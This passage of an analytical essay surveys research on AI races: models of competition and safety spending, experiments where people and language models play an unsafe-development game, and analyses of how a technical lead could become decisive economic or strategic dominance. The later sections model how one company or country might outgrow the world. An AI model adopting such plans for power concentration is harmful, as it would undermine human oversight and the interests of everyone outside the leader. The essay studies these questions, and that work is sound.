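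In the model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the industry has fewer companies than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because companies spend enough of the extra money on safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting the supply of chips could therefore help in a crowded industry and do harm in a small one. Nobody knows what the critical number is for AI, so a government can't use the model to tell which kind of industry it is regulating.

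Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In his model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the danger is greatest with two competitors, and adding more makes everyone more careful. Each competitor chooses how powerful to make its technology, and a catastrophe happens if the most powerful version passes an unknown threshold. A competitor that is slightly more careful than the most reckless one doesn't reduce the danger and only lowers its own chance of winning. All competitors therefore choose the same level of power, and the one that values winning most determines how high that level can be.

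Going beyond that level adds danger, and the reward for doing so shrinks as the number of competitors, N, grows. The extra chance of winning from a slightly more powerful technology is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.09 for ten. In this model, more competitors make the race safer if each values winning much less than it fears a catastrophe.

The two models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about what an extra company does. In Polborn's 2025 model, a careful company gives up only power, and an extra company adds no danger unless it is more reckless than all the others. In the 2026 model, an extra company takes resources from the others and uses part of them for speed. Gan's results on the number of companies also depended on whether each new company brings its own risk. A merger between two leading AI companies would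 probably help if small safety budgets are the main problem, but it could do harm if it left two giant companies that each believed one reckless step would decide the race.

Polborn also found that competitors abandon all restraint if a technological edge is decisive enough, even when they value winning very little compared with surviving. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in an unpublished article, *AI races*, that companies are unlikely to go that far, because all of them would prefer other arrangements. They could choose at random who drops out, or agree on one part of the problem, such as publishing their safety research.

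In the 2013 model, two fully hostile teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions, so a disaster is certain and each gets a payoff of 0. If they tossed a coin and the winner went ahead alone with every precaution, each could expect 0.5. Competitors therefore have the most to gain from a deal in the races where the model predicts the fewest precautions.

Ord's argument gives a good reason to expect the leaders of rival companies to look for a deal, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep it. The loser of the coin toss could secretly carry on, and the winner would then be tempted to cut corners on safety again. The leaders might also disagree about how close the race is, and one who felt ahead would refuse to settle it with a fair coin toss.

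### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 172 pairs, with each player acting as a technology company. The game is based on one in *To regulate or not* (2019), which used modelling because there wasn't enough data on real AI races.

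In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Winners, but not losers, also risked a setback that would erase all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

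The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, compared with 56 percent in each of the others, a significant difference. The results didn't support two predictions the researchers had made before collecting any data, that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that players' taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted.

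The rules help explain why even a 90 percent maximum chance of a setback didn't deter people. In a game of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs, which has a 10 percent chance. That player can expect about 99 units. But if both choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7. As in the 2013 model, the slightest edge wins everything, so players have a strong temptation to be a little careless and find it hard to ignore a rival's carelessness.

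The researchers also looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But the researchers had planned to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the relationship was much weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

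The evidence about the effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again, possibly because reckless players tend to get ahead.

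Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that everyone in the experiment had a rival and the same prize to win. Without a group that played alone, or for a smaller prize gap, the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. It also gave players no reason to worry about harming anyone else, since a setback affected only the winner. People might be more careful if a mistake could also hurt their rival, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm. The finding that people respond to a rival's carelessness is plausible and fits the models, but a new experiment is needed to test it.

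### The same race with language models

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices varied enormously from one model to another:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
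| Gemini models | 73–83% |

People's strategies also varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but didn't behave much like people, because it responded far less to its rival's last move.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither chose it steadily more often as the groups grew. This doesn't settle the disagreement about the effect of more rivals, because larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions.

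When the models were told to play a company executive, switching from the most cautious description of that executive to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk made almost no difference. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models were following an instruction and the people were not.

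It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small, old and not among the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the game's next state only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent. In another test, changing the story around the game altered its choices when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. The stronger models may well have understood more. Even so, the results are better evidence of how these models respond to a prompt than of how an AI company would treat a rival.

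### What AI companies and governments have done

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

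That same month, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The clause makes a rival's weaker safeguards an official reason for OpenAI to loosen its own, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has done so. Anthropic also gave competition as one of its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

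*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and concludes that these companies neglect catastrophic risks. But it predicts that fierce competition will increase spending on preventing many other kinds of accident. A company loses customers if its model leaks their data or deletes their files, so this spending is hard to distinguish from spending on a better product.

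Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Anthropic has long made a related argument about a "race to the top", in which a careful company that competes successfully puts pressure on the others to follow. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, and an OpenAI researcher has publicly criticised Anthropic for inadequately testing whether its models could do AI research.

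Both sides may be right about different risks. Customers can see whether a model follows instructions, so companies compete on that, but customers can't easily see whether a company skipped a month of tests for a disaster that has never happened. If the disaster did happen, much of the harm would fall on people who had never bought the product. Competition should therefore improve safety where customers notice failures quickly, and do least to prevent rare catastrophes, which are the main worry of people who fear the race to superintelligence.

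The plainest government statement comes from Pete Hegseth. According to Lawfare, he predicted that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins" when he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems. His instruction to accept the risk of imperfect alignment turns the trade-off in the 2013 model into policy. Lawfare also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by innovating faster instead of burdening American developers with rules. These statements show what officials are willing to accept, but they don't show how many tests the armed forces have skipped or which rules would have passed without the competition.

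There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened some of its tests, and that both companies and officials cite rivals as a reason to accept more risk. The evidence that rivals caused them to accept it is weaker. A company that wants revenue sooner has a motive to blame its competitors. Tests may also be shorter because automation can do in days what once took people weeks, so a shorter test is not necessarily a worse one. Better evidence would come from comparing how thoroughly a company tests similar models when a rival is about to release one and when no rival is close to a release.

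## How a technical lead could grow

A company that cuts its safety tests from months to days may gain a few weeks on its rivals. How much those weeks are worth depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

Software efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If it doubles every T months, a company that is L months ahead has software 2^(L/T) times as efficient as its rival's. A three-month lead therefore makes the company's software 1.4 times as efficient if efficiency doubles every six months, and 8 times as efficient if it doubles every month.

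| Efficiency doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

A company whose software is eight times as efficient could run about eight times as many AI researchers on the same chips, though the efficiency doesn't make an AI eight times as capable. At the slowest pace in the table, a company would need an 18-month lead to have that advantage.

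The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who put the recent doubling time at about six months. They think automating AI research could cut it to one or two months.

### Months and ideas

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that someone could get far enough ahead to dominate the world even if AI progress is gradual. People who expect gradual progress often doubt this. In his view, the strongest country has several times since the Industrial Revolution been capable of defeating the entire world of 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way,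 without any sudden jump.

The leader would have to keep its discoveries secret. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also expected that AI companies could live on investors' money for years without selling products that rivals could copy. This looks less likely now that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

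Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader knows 10 things its rival doesn't, and the rival learns 40 new things a year, the leader is three months ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold for everyone, the rival learns 400 things a year, and knowing 10 extra things puts the leader only about nine days ahead. The leader would need to know 100 extra things to stay three months ahead.

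Whether it can find that many depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two companies that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating on a ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the time between them stays the same. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but still thought a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

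The factor of 8 in the table therefore assumes that the follower stays three months behind while both companies speed up. That is more likely if each company's progress comes mainly from its own AI than if it comes from discoveries that everyone shares.

### Three feedback loops

A leader could build on its own progress in three ways. Its AI can help with the research that produces better AI. Its users provide data and experience that help it improve the next version. And a better AI brings in more income, which buys more computing power.

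These feedback loops widen a lead only if rivals don't benefit from them equally. A company gains an advantage by keeping its best model for its own researchers, and gives up part of that advantage when it sells the model to everyone. Similarly, income widens the lead only if the leader can buy chips that its rivals can't.

The income loop is already running inside AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Most of their spending still comes from investors, though, so a company that looks like the winner can buy more computing power before it has earned the money. In the wider economy, the loop is still weak. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past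 three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

The research loop could be much faster, because it doesn't have to wait for customers or new factories. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its strength by multiplying three numbers, r × e × c:

- r is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.
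- e is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
- c is the number of points AI gains on that index when software efficiency rises by 1 percent.

If the result is more than 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. The economists set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 0.065, so e has to be at least 15 percent for the result to reach 1. Their rough estimate of e since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, so the loop's strength is about 0.6.

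At that strength, a 10 percent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of about 6 percent, then one of 3.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 25 percent. Feedback more than doubles the effect of the original improvement, but each round is smaller than the one before.

This conclusion could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1, and e would need to be only about 7 percent, which is less than their estimate of its current value. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists think e has been rising lately, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining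 acceleration in the near future.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The estimate of e depends on how much faster engineers work with AI, and reports of this speedup vary widely. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about 4 times. Another report that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

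These figures measure different things, so they may all be right. Suppose writing code takes half of the time in a research project, and AI makes that work eight times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would be just twice as fast. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since an AI may write more of them than a person would for the same job.

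*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour for the same computing power, while greater capability lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. In the example, more efficient coding can at most double the project's speed. If AI also learned to do half of the remaining work, the limit would rise to four times the original speed.

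AI is already very good at some of this work. According to the developers' own tests, models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours. But they usually fail at complex debugging. Research that Cunningham and colleagues review found that experts rate AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but that AI has weaknesses in both choosing what to work on and carrying it out.

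This unevenness could produce a burst of progress that soon stops. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed, no matter how good the AI is. AI might also become very good at optimizing software, where it can easily check its results, without getting much better at the tasks most customers pay for. A company could then have a growing lead in AI research but only a small lead in anything it could sell.

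### Whether computing power is the limit

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as time to think. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, many might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

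It is unclear how much this would slow progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily extra research labour can substitute for computing power, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour is a good substitute, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with the chips they had. The second accounts for the need to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the frontier ones, which keep growing. In that model, labour can hardly replace computing power, and a company that wants to progress ten times faster needs about ten times as much of both.

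Cunningham's team, which includes both economists behind that study, now calls the study's findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measuring how much each gets done. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

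Eth and Davidson are more optimistic that software alone could drive an acceleration. They argue that once AI systems can do all the research into AI software, that research may yield enough improvement for progress to keep speeding up. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits. Both studies rely heavily on the same estimates of how much progress software research yields, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't settle the dispute either, because it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents the acceleration.

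If the need to run experiments limits progress, the company with the most chips has a better chance of pulling ahead than the one with the cleverest software. Pulling ahead in secret would also be harder, because data centers are much easier to see than ideas.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Even without self-improving AI, a country might turn a technical lead into a growing economic one. In what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, economic feedback keeps widening the lead until the follower can't catch up. His model tracks four gaps between two competing economies: x for the quality of their AI, z for how widely they use it, h for their hardware and y for their income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much.

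The first three gaps change at these rates per year:

- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)
- Use: dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The leader's head start comes from φ, ξ and ψ, which last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative value means the follower catches up, for example by copying the leader, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can.

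The other letters stand for the effects of one gap on another. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it more widely (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). A shortage of hardware slows the spread of AI (τ), but income pays for more hardware (μ). The income gap depends on the gaps in technology, use and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

When hardware is plentiful, any positive λ₁ makes a lead grow. A lead can also grow when λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, as long as βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower is still copying the leader's technology.

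When hardware is scarce, the leader can still extend its lead if it spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centers. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points to DeepSeek, whose efficient models helped close the gap in capability. A country with equally good models may still use them less and have fewer data centers to run them.

### What the simulations found

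Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for most of the parameters. In half of the runs, investment in ordinary capital responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half it responded slowly. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the follower was catching up, and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Catching up, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Catching up, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
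|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the follower catches up, but it makes a hundredfold gap more likely within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap tended to grow, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

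A hundredfold gap would be extraordinary. To open one in two decades from an equal start, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. AI progress was self-reinforcing (λ₁ was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached such a gap, and these runs took about ten years on average to get there. Almost all the others depended on the leader spending its extra income on hardware.

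These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs. He had no good evidence for many of the values, so he made the ranges wide and gave every value in a range the same chance. For example, he drew λ₁ from between −0.30 and 0.50, and that range alone makes it positive in about five-eighths of the runs.

The result depends heavily on the choice of range. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those, or about 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. Someone who accepted everything else in the model but thought self-reinforcing progress had only a 10 percent chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time, rather than 51 percent.

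The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on guesses. Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would improve technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed would last as an advantage over the follower. If only a tenth of it lasted, the limit would be about 0.2. The ranges for β and ρ favour the leader too. Their product averages 0.25, while the product of two negative λs is never more than 0.11, so the lead usually grows unless hardware runs short.

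The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Sytsma shows that dropping this assumption would change how quickly a lead grows, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from growing. It may matter more that followers in the model don't form alliances or try harder as they fall further behind, and that the AI always does what its owners want, so the leader never loses control of it. Someone who expects a hurried project to end in disaster would see the model as covering only the cases where it doesn't.

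### Acting late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader's income had reached five times its own. In a strategy he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. To do this, the follower needs some control over what the leader needs, such as part of its supply chain. A milder strategy, ecosystem containment, limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI.

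The table shows how often the strongest version of each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one:

| | Self-reinforcing progress | No self-reinforcing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress reinforces itself, weakening the other loops usually only delays a hundredfold gap. Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by only about 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented only about a quarter of these gaps.

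The low success rate partly reflects how Sytsma defined strong denial. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so it can make a positive λ₁ negative only if λ₁ started below 0.06, and the range goes up to 0.50. A blockade that stopped most of the leader's AI research would have a much larger effect. The result is a good reason not to rely on moderate restrictions late in a race, but it doesn't show that a follower would be helpless. The result also gives a follower that expects self-reinforcing progress a reason to act early, which could make the race more dangerous.

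### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson extends the economic argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, if two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one keeps the same share of their combined output. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all the work, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

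Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. One country starts with an output of 60 and initially grows at 1 percent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 and initially grows at 0.67 percent. In Davidson's equation, output after t years is Y/(1 − kYt), where Y is starting output and k is a constant, here 1/6,000.

| Year | The country | Rest of the world | The country's share |
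|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The country ends up with nearly everything without attacking anyone. No real economy could follow this equation for long, since output would become infinite in year 100, but the country would be dominant well before then.

Trade makes this harder. A country with 25 percent of world output, about the American share, would fall behind if the rest of the world traded freely and grew as a single economy. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might get there if it led in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

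A country that stopped trading would also lose access to things it can't make, such as the machines used to produce advanced chips. Davidson thinks it might accept this loss. If output fell to a third everywhere, the country would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years.

Davidson's strongest objection to his own argument is that followers could copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A superintelligent system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, against the wishes of its own companies and probably many of its voters. Davidson thinks it might do so if it joined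 with its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries, if it extended its existing export controls on chips, or if a small group had seized power.

One reader, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong, thought copying would get much harder once AI did the research, because human spies would have nobody to recruit and the leader's AI could protect its secrets from hackers. They thought even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This may be right about the research, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart to see how it was made.

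A country could also make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others anticipated its plan, and its lead would then stay the same size.

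Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to use it to build factories and robots before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that pace the company would have only $1.7 trillion. He now thinks a burst of software progress might give the company much more advanced AI to start with, which would make faster doubling more plausible. The company would still have to build all this without its government intervening.

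## How a technical lead shrinks

A leader can outgrow its rivals only if they don't catch up first. AI companies have caught up with one another many times, and even followers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power have usually stayed within a year of the frontier.

But copying a new technique narrows the gap only if the technique helps followers more than it helps the leader, as Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, points out in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose the leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower, and a published method makes everyone's training twice as efficient. The follower's next model will be better, but the leader will still have a tenfold advantage.

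### How followers catch up

Published research is the cheapest source of ideas. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, along with a report on its methods. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) notes that public documents describe all the main savings in the model underneath R1. One is that the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. But OpenAI and Google could read the same documents, so publication helped the leaders too.

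Followers also learn something just from seeing that a result is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it could be done. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 but revealed little about how it was built. Several other companies still had reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek's R1 seems to have needed only about a tenth of the computation. Knowing that a result is possible helps followers more than leaders, because leaders have nobody ahead of them to show which ideas will work. Followers still have to do some research themselves, however. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for training their final models.

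People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed. In April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than three points behind the best model then available. The new staff probably helped, but Meta also had enormous computing power.

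AI researchers move from the United States to China less often than the famous examples suggest. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one six years later. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

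In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. About 4 billion were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, though these lost some of its ability. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 72 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Epoch AI's rough guess is that a follower using distillation needs several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

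Theft could close a gap much faster. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Plans like these can save a follower years of design work, but it still has to get the chips made. A thief who copied a finished model's weights would catch up with that model immediately.

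Open-weight releases legally give away the finished model. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's offerings. As long as some developers keep publishing good models, no competitor has to be further behind the leader than the best open-weight model is. But developers can stop publishing them. Alibaba made its name with open-weight models, yet TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the company's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, as closed.

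Finally, computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less earlier. Some of this comes from better software as well as better chips. Leaders can use both, so cheaper computing makes older capabilities widely available without bringing followers much closer to the current frontier.

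Even a follower that learned all of a new model's secrets on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would be improving in the meantime. So followers that mostly copy will probably stay a few months behind. To get in front, they have to invent something themselves or get more computing power.

### The gap in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best single record of these gaps. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From 2023 to around the end of 2025, every model that set a new high score was American.

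Other measurements use different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks, as The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

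| Who is behind | When | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Average since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
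| Open-weight models | December 3, 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

China's gap is larger than that of open-weight models, even though the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The main reason is that the Chinese average goes back to 2023, when the gap was sometimes much wider.

The figures also depend on when the lag is measured. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, so by December 3 it was 93 days. A follower that releases a model every four months, each two months behind at release, is between two and six months behind at any given time.

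Counting back to when the frontier passed a follower's score can also understate the follower's lag, because the frontier moves in jumps. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. But three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, a follower would need more than six months to gain those 7.8 points.

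It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI found that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Inc. Russia reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by about 3 percent on benchmarks in the autumn, down from 9 percent in May. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that the gap could soon reach nine months. A percentage gap can shrink because a test has become too easy, since a leader that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. The estimates in months are more informative, but they show no clear trend.

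### Changes of leader and the 2023 forecast

The leaders' advantages over one another have been much shorter. In January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were almost level on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. Anthropic had not led that index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI then retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169.

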